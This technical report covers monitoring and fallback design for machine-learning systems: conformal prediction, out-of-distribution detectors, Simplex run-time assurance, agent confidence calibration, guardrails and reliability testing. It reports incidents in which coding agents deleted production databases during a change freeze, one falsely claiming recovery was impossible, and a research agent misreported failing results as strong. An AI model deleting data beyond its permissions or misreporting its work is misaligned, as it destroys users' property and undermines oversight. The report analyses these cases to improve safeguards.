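With 999 known scans and α = 10%, q is the 900th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a scan a 96% probability of being healthy, the set is "healthy". If it gives 55% to healthy, 40% to pneumonia and 5% to tumour, the set is "healthy or pneumonia", and the system can pass the scan to a doctor.

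The set for a new case is guaranteed to contain the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the new scan comes from the same source as the 999 known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 900. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model produces large sets, which are of little use.

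It assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the known cases and the new one is equally likely. That assumption fails at the second hospital. It also fails when a fleet of cars moves from summer into winter, or when a software agent's own actions change its later inputs.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If a tenth of the scans show a rare tumour, the sets could contain the right label for only 45% of those scans and 95% of the rest, and still average 90%. More than 10% of the single-label sets could also be wrong, and no doctor will check those readings. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies a related method that aims to limit selective risk both overall and within groups of questions.

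### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or population than the training data. OOD detectors score each input by how unfamiliar it appears. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined the two main approaches in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. One uses the model's output, such as the highest probability it assigns to any label, and treats a low value as a sign that the input may be OOD. The other uses the model's features, the internal numbers that describe an input, and measures how far they are from those of the training examples.

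Developers usually set the threshold by running familiar inputs through the detector and choosing the value that accepts 95% of them, so one familiar input in twenty causes a false alarm. Li and colleagues used this setting to test detectors that rely on the model's output. Across 14 image models, these detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

In one of their smaller experiments, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A feature-based detector did barely better than chance, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

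Adding an "other" category helps only with foreign inputs that resemble the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples, recognised bottles and cans as foreign but failed on hamsters and mice. Hodge and colleagues report a more encouraging result for CLIP, a large model trained on images and text. It detected foreign images that closely resembled the familiar ones with over 90% accuracy, but only after researchers had given it the names of the foreign categories, so this approach is useful when someone has anticipated those categories.

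Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many errors. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for European roads. A detector should flag a Chinese traffic sign because it is outside the car's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The way developers configured the training may also have kept the model from learning a sign that was in the data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) adds that a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs, so a good detector will reject some correct answers, and it will accept wrong ones when the input resembles the training data.

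### Checking outputs against rules

A monitor can also compare the system's behaviour with an explicit rule. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present a framework called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). It starts from a safety requirement that engineers write in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time. One of their examples is

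G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) ⟹ F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8)).

A formula can require that whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. Software then turns the formula into a small monitor program.

A test of the idea used a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required the detector to identify any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames. In 100 ordinary drives, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed silently in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of these drives, a low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised an alarm. The monitor's computing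 time was less than 0.1% of the detector's.

In the two misses, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule covered pedestrians, so it did not flag an object that the detector had labelled as something else. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. Checking that rule requires the true label of every object, which a simulator has but a car on the road does not.

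Yang and Wang identified failures by checking the detector's output against the same rule that the monitor enforces. The 93.5% figure is therefore evidence that the monitor applies its rule well, but it doesn't measure what share of all dangerous errors the rule covers. Their 95% confidence interval for false alarms extends to 3.6% of ordinary drives, which would be about one unnecessary intervention in every 28 drives.

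Rules are more reliable when they use quantities that do not come from the model. Yang and Wang suggest two rules that do not rely on the model's description of the world. One limits how much money an automated trader may have at risk over any five minutes, and the other sets a boundary for drones, which the monitor enforces using satellite positioning. They have not tested either rule.

### Estimating performance by situation

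Some conditions are known to be hard before any particular error occurs. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating domain into situations, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk", and keep a separate performance estimate for each. With their neutral starting assumption, the estimate and its uncertainty are

estimate = (successes + 1) ÷ (observations + 2),

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (observations + 2).

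The method was applied to an object detector and a large set of driving images. Over all conditions, the detector found 65% of the people in the images. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 out of 22, from which the method estimates a detection rate of 25% with an uncertainty of 8%. Twenty-two observations are few, especially if several came from the same image, but they strongly suggest that the overall figure does not apply in those conditions. There was only one observation of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method's estimate for that case is 33% with an uncertainty of 67%, which is mainly useful as a sign that engineers need to collect more data.

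When the system can't identify its situation with certainty, it can split the evidence between the possible situations according to their probabilities. If it estimates an 80% chance that it is raining, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

CUBICS cannot identify an individual error, because each update requires knowing whether the detector was right. It is instead useful for deciding where a system should not operate or needs more testing. The number of situations multiplies with every condition added, so many will have almost no data. The method also gives old observations as much weight as new ones and counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly ahead. Herd and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that the overall estimate does not account for situations nobody has defined.

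### Confidence in language models

Developers can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to words, or they can ask the model how confident it is. Asking works with any commercial model, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reply is also generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which may have little to do with how often the model is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. A measure based on word probabilities separates their right and wrong answers much better.

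Some larger models can state their confidence fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. More accurate models also earn better Brier scores, so the ranking does not measure self-knowledge alone.

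Abstention is a simpler signal, but training may discourage it. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance, which reinforces overconfidence. Its own scoring penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In the current rankings in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate, answering 79% of questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. Of the questions it does not answer correctly, it answers 4% wrongly instead of declining. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, so a model does not need to know much to decline when it should.

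A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it declines to answer too often. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked open models about concepts that do not exist. The models gave made-up answers 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Those that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. For this reason, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage, so that no method scores better just by answering less.

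### Confidence in agents

Agents are harder to judge because success depends on many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each finished patch and estimated the probability that it worked. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a working patch gets a higher estimate than a failed one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

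| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Overconfidence is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A standard statistical correction reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.01 but could not improve its discrimination. After the correction, a manager would know that about a third of the patches work but still have little idea which ones.

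Confidence estimates made during the work were no better as a signal to stop. As the tasks went on, confidence fell in 97% of the Claude runs and 71% of the GPT runs, by similar amounts whether the run eventually succeeded or failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one case, a reviewer with ordinary instructions gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. When told to look for bugs, the reviewer noticed that another part of the program would drop the new data before anyone saw it and lowered the estimate to 25%, and the fix did fail. Discrimination rose to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini but did not improve for GPT, and with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. The reviewers could read the code but not the test results, so a team that runs its tests should do better.

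Later work also finds that agents are overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), agents estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks. Requiring agents to do more to track their own uncertainty also lowered average success across models from 28.6% to 27.0%.

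Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on a set of customer service tasks but not on a set of general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Developers who want an agent to hand over tasks it is likely to fail need discrimination, which has improved less than calibration.

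### False alarms and shared blind spots

Every threshold balances missed errors against false alarms, and the harm from each depends on how well the fallback works. As errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of referrals. At 1,000 referrals, the monitor in the scan example catches 60% of the errors and rejects about 7% of the correct readings, so a doctor finds an error in three referrals out of ten. If the developers improve the classifier until it makes only 10 errors in 10,000 scans, and the monitor still catches and rejects the same percentages, the monitor will refer 6 errors and about 736 correct readings. A doctor who finds only one error in 124 referrals may stop looking carefully.

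A monitor can fail on the same cases as the model it checks. If a model is wrong on 5% of cases and its monitor independently misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of all cases are undetected errors. If the monitor learned from the same data as the model and misses 60% of the errors, that rises to 3%. As with backup systems in aircraft, the developer should have to show that the model and monitor fail independently.

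Using models from different companies may not provide that independence. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict, before the work began, whether an agent would succeed at each task. All three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were right. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced agreement to 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were right. Reviewers were also overconfident about patches written by another company's model.

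A more basic limit on a detector that reads the model's own features is the information those features contain. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, an advantage no real detector has. It still could not fully separate them, because the features lacked some of the necessary information.

A check is more independent when it uses evidence that the model did not produce. A radar echo can show that something solid is 20 metres ahead, whether the camera system classifies it as a pedestrian or a statue. For software agents, the evidence may be a test result or a known reference value. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a research agent that reported "Pipeline is in strong state" when its program scored about 17 and the existing method scored 3,395. A monitor could have caught this by comparing the two scores.

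## Handing over to a fallback

### The Simplex architecture

A monitor that detects an error needs a fallback to hand control to. The best-known design for this comes from industrial control software of the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve its yield. Management never adopted the improvement because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change the code had stopped production.

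Running the software on three computers and taking a majority vote does not make upgrades safer. If only one computer gets the new version, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If two get it and it contains a bug, they outvote the one that still works.

The Simplex architecture instead combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified is safe, and a decision module. The module normally lets the advanced controller act, and switches to the simple one when the equipment gets too close to danger. The two controllers can give different commands, as long as both keep the equipment within its safety limits. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to insert bugs into the control program while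 it was running, and the bugs could not make the control any worse.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items. A small verified program then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever faults the fast program has.

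It may be impossible to tell whether a controller's command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check what state the command would lead to, and reject it if the simple controller might be unable to recover from that state. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal controller runs complex software that was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

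Engineers call this general approach run-time assurance. It suits learned systems because the safety argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that engineers can change that controller without repeating the verification, so they could retrain a network and put it behind the same switch. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller.

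*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the switch and the simple controller both run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the advanced controller, one crash can disable all three.

### The recoverable set and the time budget

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit at that moment. It is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

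The decision module has to switch while the state is still recoverable. For a car heading towards a wall, the condition is

v·t + v² ÷ (2b) ≤ s,

where v is the speed, b the braking deceleration, s the distance to the wall, and t the total time needed to detect the problem, decide to brake and apply the brakes. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 25 metres. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car has 5 metres to spare, which it covers in a quarter of a second. A monitor that takes 0.3 seconds would detect the danger correctly and still be too late.

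Designers add a margin because the decision module checks the state only at intervals. They commonly shrink the recoverable set by the most the state can change between two checks. For a system moving at 20 metres per second and checked ten times per second, the margin would have to be at least 2 metres.

For simple systems, engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance. For complex ones, the computer can simulate the fallback manoeuvre as the system runs and check that it ends somewhere the system can stay, such as a parking space or a holding circle in the air. This method works even if the fallback controller is unverified, because the system can follow the last manoeuvre that passed the check if the controller fails to find a new safe one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses the method to prove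 that groups of simulated F-16s would not collide, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

Both methods depend on a model of the physical world. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 67 metres, and a module programmed with a distance of 25 metres will switch too late. The module also has to get the wall's position from a source other than the network driving the car, or it will miss the same obstacles that network misses.

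Designers must also decide when to switch back to the advanced controller. If it regains control as soon as the state is safe, it may cause the same problem again, and the system can switch rapidly between the two controllers. The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) waits until the system is both safe and stable. Other designs wait for a human operator to assess the problem.

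A system of this kind has saved at least one pilot's life. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case the pilot was the advanced controller, and the fallback was this one simple manoeuvre, which every pilot knows.

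Auto GCAS is designed to wait until almost the last moment. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. An earlier recovery would leave more room for error, but it would interrupt pilots who were about to pull up themselves. Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

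### Safety nets for neural networks

A fallback can also be a table of correct answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on networks for aircraft collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. ACAS X is a new generation of collision avoidance systems. Its version for conventional aircraft, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to climb or descend, and its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises turns. The designers of ACAS X calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in tables. One ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

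A neural network can reproduce such a table in a few megabytes, but it makes occasional errors, and a wrong turn could take one aircraft towards the other. A safety net corrects these errors.

1. Developers train the network on every situation in the table.
2. They run the network on every situation again and compare its advice with the table's.
3. They store each situation that the network gets wrong in a smaller table of exceptions, together with the correct advice.
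4. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest one in the original table. If that situation is among the exceptions, the system gives the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center applied this to HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems inspired by early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

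| System | Networks | Situations per network | Correct without the exceptions | Size of networks | Size of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

With the exceptions included, both systems gave exactly the same advice as the original table in every situation it lists. On a workstation each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while ACAS X updates its advice about once a second. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units needed the least memory. A less accurate network would match the table just as well, but would need a longer list of exceptions.

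This is a much stronger result than a low error rate on a test set, because the developers checked every case. It also gives regulators evidence they rarely get for a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to put a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data, but statistical theory gives only very loose limits for large networks. This system has no new inputs, because it rounds every situation to one the developers have checked.

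But the rounding also limits the guarantee. In the HCAS table, the largest distances between aircraft are 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet. An aircraft at 45,000 feet gets the advice for 48,000, and nobody has shown that this advice is best at 45,000. The first safety net, which Damour and colleagues built for ACAS Xu in 2021, did better here because they used formal verification to check the network over continuous regions of the input space. However, they did this only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value for the time until the aircraft would be closest.

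HCAS and VCAS are also much smaller than the real systems. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from zero to about 1,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. They warn against treating their memory figures as an estimate for a certified system.

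The method works only where engineers have a complete table of correct answers that they can trust. If the table contains bad advice, the safety net will reproduce it. Nobody has a table of every possible street scene with the right label for each pedestrian, or of every request a user might make to a language model. Developers of those systems have to use monitors that miss some errors and raise some false alarms.

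### When a handover makes things worse

A fallback can cause harm as well as prevent it. A simple formula for the risk of harm per decision is

R = e(1 − d) + e·d·f + (1 − e)·a·f,

where e is the main system's error rate, d is the share of errors that the monitor detects, a is the share of correct decisions on which it raises a false alarm, and f is the chance that the fallback causes harm. The terms cover errors that the monitor misses, errors that it catches but the fallback handles badly, and false alarms after which the fallback does damage that the main system would not have done.

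Suppose the main system makes one error in 1,000 decisions, the monitor catches 99% of errors and raises a false alarm on 2% of correct decisions, and the fallback causes harm once in 100 handovers. The total risk is then about 0.00022, or 220 harmful outcomes per million decisions, compared with 1,000 per million without the monitor. The table shows how the total risk changes if the developers improve one number at a time.

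| Harmful outcomes per million decisions | Missed errors | Caught errors handled badly | False alarms handled badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 10 | 200 | 220 |
| Detection rate raised to 99.9% | 1 | 10 | 200 | 211 |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Fallback harm cut to 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 31 |
| Error rate cut to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 202 |

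With the starting values, about nine-tenths of the risk comes from false alarms, so catching more errors hardly helps. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the total risk to about 0.00003. In the last row, the main system makes one error in 10,000 decisions. On its own it would cause 100 harmful outcomes per million decisions, and adding this monitor would double that number.

Rearranging the formula shows when this happens. A monitor reduces the risk only if

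f < e·d ÷ (e·d + (1 − e)·a).

The right-hand side is the share of alarms that are genuine. With the starting values it is 4.7%, so the monitor is worth having as long as the fallback causes harm in fewer than 4.7% of handovers. When the model's error rate falls to one in 10,000, only 0.5% of alarms are genuine, and a fallback that causes harm in 1% of handovers is no longer good enough. Developers who improve a model therefore need to adjust its monitor too.

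The formula makes two large simplifications. It assumes that every undetected error causes harm, though many are harmless. It also uses the same f after a real error as after a false alarm. After a real error, the fallback may start from a worse position, such as in a car already drifting out of its lane. If f were 10% for real errors and 1% for false alarms, the starting total would rise from 220 to about 309.

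It also weights all harms equally. If a missed error does more damage than a bad handover, a certifier would need to weight the terms by severity, which could shift the balance back towards catching more errors.

### People as the fallback

In many automated systems the fallback is a person. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

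The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The preliminary report gives no probable cause, so it is unclear why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

Until then, the car had behaved as a safe-fail design should. It stopped, which was the correct safe state, and requested help on the point that mattered. The harm could only have come from the human fallback. The Simplex architecture can rely on its simple controller because engineers have verified it. Nobody can verify a person in that way, and someone who has answered correctly a thousand times may still make a mistake.

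Sha discusses a medical device that deals with this problem. After major surgery, patients can often give themselves morphine by pressing a button on a pump. A patient in pain is an unverifiable component who may press the button too often, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. A car could treat a remote assistant's answers similarly, accepting any answer that keeps it stationary but requiring a second confirmation before driving past something that looks like a school bus. The car would then sometimes wait unnecessarily behind parked buses.

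Car companies say they already have this kind of protection. In an inquiry published by Senator Markey's office (2026), seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. The inquiry concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on this. It also found that the companies accept different communication delays, so each has in effect set its own time budget. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can estimate how much risk the handovers add, or whether the assistants are likely to be overloaded as fleets grow.

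### Fallbacks for software agents

The idea of a recoverable state also applies to software agents. A deleted file is recoverable as long as a backup exists, and a bank transfer is recoverable until the bank sends it. The time budget is therefore how long someone has to undo the action, which may be 30 days for a file in the recycle bin and zero for an email.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. According to SaaStr's account, after nine days of work the agent deleted the production database, which held the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems.

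The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that recovery was impossible. Vanlightly's *Remediation* reports that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature, which also reverses database changes. The system therefore had a working fallback, but Lemkin was relying on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him whether one existed.

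Four kinds of protection could have limited the harm.

With **staged commits**, the agent works on a copy, and a separate step applies its changes to the live system after someone checks them. Sha and colleagues used the same idea for factory software in 1995. They ran the new program alongside the old one without using the new program's output, switched over once that output had settled, and switched back if the change failed. In the Replit case, the agent could delete live data directly. Replit's current documentation describes a separate production database for published apps, so a mistake in the development database need not destroy customer records. Publishing still changes the structure of the live database, so someone needs to check those changes before they take effect.

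**Reversible actions.** The system replaces a permanent action with one that someone can undo. For example, a "delete" command can hide records for 30 days before erasing them. The agent must also have no access to the undo mechanism. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a founder who posts as lifeof_jer described a later case in which a coding agent deleted a production database and its volume-level backups with a single command. The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for a person watching the screen to step in.

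With a **spending limit**, a bank or cloud provider refuses payments above a fixed total. If an agent can spend at most €200 a day and its owner checks the account every three days, the loss before anyone notices is at most €600. The limit has to apply to the total because an agent could otherwise split a large purchase into small ones. Other quantities can be limited too. A database that let the agent delete at most 20 records an hour would have preserved nearly all of SaaStr's data, although it would also slow legitimate cleaning.

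**Human approval.** The agent prepares an action, and a person has to confirm it before it takes effect. Access rights must enforce this. Lemkin's freeze was meant to have the same effect, but the agent could still carry out the deletion. The person also needs accurate information about what they are approving. Someone who would readily accept a request to "tidy up the database" is likely to stop and think if asked to "permanently delete 1,206 executive records". The software should generate the description of the action from the command itself, since the agent's summary may be wrong.

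An owner who is asked to approve too many harmless actions will probably start approving them without reading the requests, like the doctor with too many false alarms. It makes sense to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, and to use staging, backups and limits for the rest.

### Guardrails for large models

Developers often surround large language models with guardrails, which are filters and rules that block certain requests, answers or actions. Safety researchers at the University of York object that these guardrails are hard to place and measure.

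The altitude-hold guard on an aircraft sits between the network and the control surfaces, where every command has to pass. A guard on a language model has no equally obvious place, because the model can do harm through an answer, an email, or a program that someone runs a month later. A filter on requests has to judge them before anyone knows how the model will respond. A filter on final answers is too late if the model has already acted through other software. A check on each action may approve ten steps that are individually harmless but together send a customer's data to a stranger.

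Measurement is difficult because no one has a complete list of what the guardrail should catch. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of 1,000 harmful requests in a test. That figure applies only to those requests, and people trying to get past the filter will use others. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. People also disagree about which requests are harmful, so they will disagree about the false-alarm rate. Without credible values for d and a, a developer cannot use the risk formula to show that the guardrail helps.

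The objection is much weaker for limits on what an agent can do. A tester can check whether a database rejects a delete command by sending one with the agent's access rights. But such limits only prevent harm done through the systems that enforce them. A €200 spending limit will stop an agent from emptying a bank account, but it won't protect a user who follows the agent's wrong advice about a medicine.

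## Testing safe-fail behaviour before deployment

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Sending one forbidden delete command can show that a database refuses it. But most claims about safe failure concern how often something goes wrong. To support those claims, a tester has to run many trials and know how strong the evidence is if nothing goes wrong in them.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester runs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5% and sees no failure, then either the true failure rate is below p or the tester has had the kind of luck that comes at most one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below p. The number of trials follows from

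(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3 ÷ p.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 |

The tester has to choose the plan before testing starts. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then adds another 174 gives the system a second chance to pass, so a system that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

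Under the rule, showing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without such a failure. One aircraft flying continuously would need about 342,000 years to complete them. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years.

### Why waiting for failures does not work

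Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

They also examined a shortcut, which is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and then extrapolate. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

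Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs fast. With one real input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. They doubted that many systems would qualify, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check every answer. A scan classifier partly fits this exception. It can read a million stored scans quickly, but doctors first have to establish what each one shows.

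Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance of a further t clean hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. In data from a command and control system, debugging also had diminishing returns because the common bugs turned up first. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

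The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

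Test driving can feasibly demonstrate the rates of more frequent events. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation requires about 3.9 million injury-free miles. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion therefore applied to deaths and, because real cars do have accidents, to precise estimates of injuries. It still holds for rare catastrophic events; Herd and colleagues wrote in 2026 that demonstrating their rate by mileage remains impractical.

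According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at the standard's most demanding level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Counting what is already known

Assessors usually have some evidence before testing begins, such as design reviews, simulations or a verified emergency brake, and they can use Bayesian statistics to combine it with test results. The usual method requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when the test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on which prior they choose.

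Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the true failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, along with a floor that no vehicle could beat. The method then finds, among all the distributions that fit those statements, the one that gives the least favourable result. For a test without failures, their theorem leads to

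n ≥ ln(19(1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

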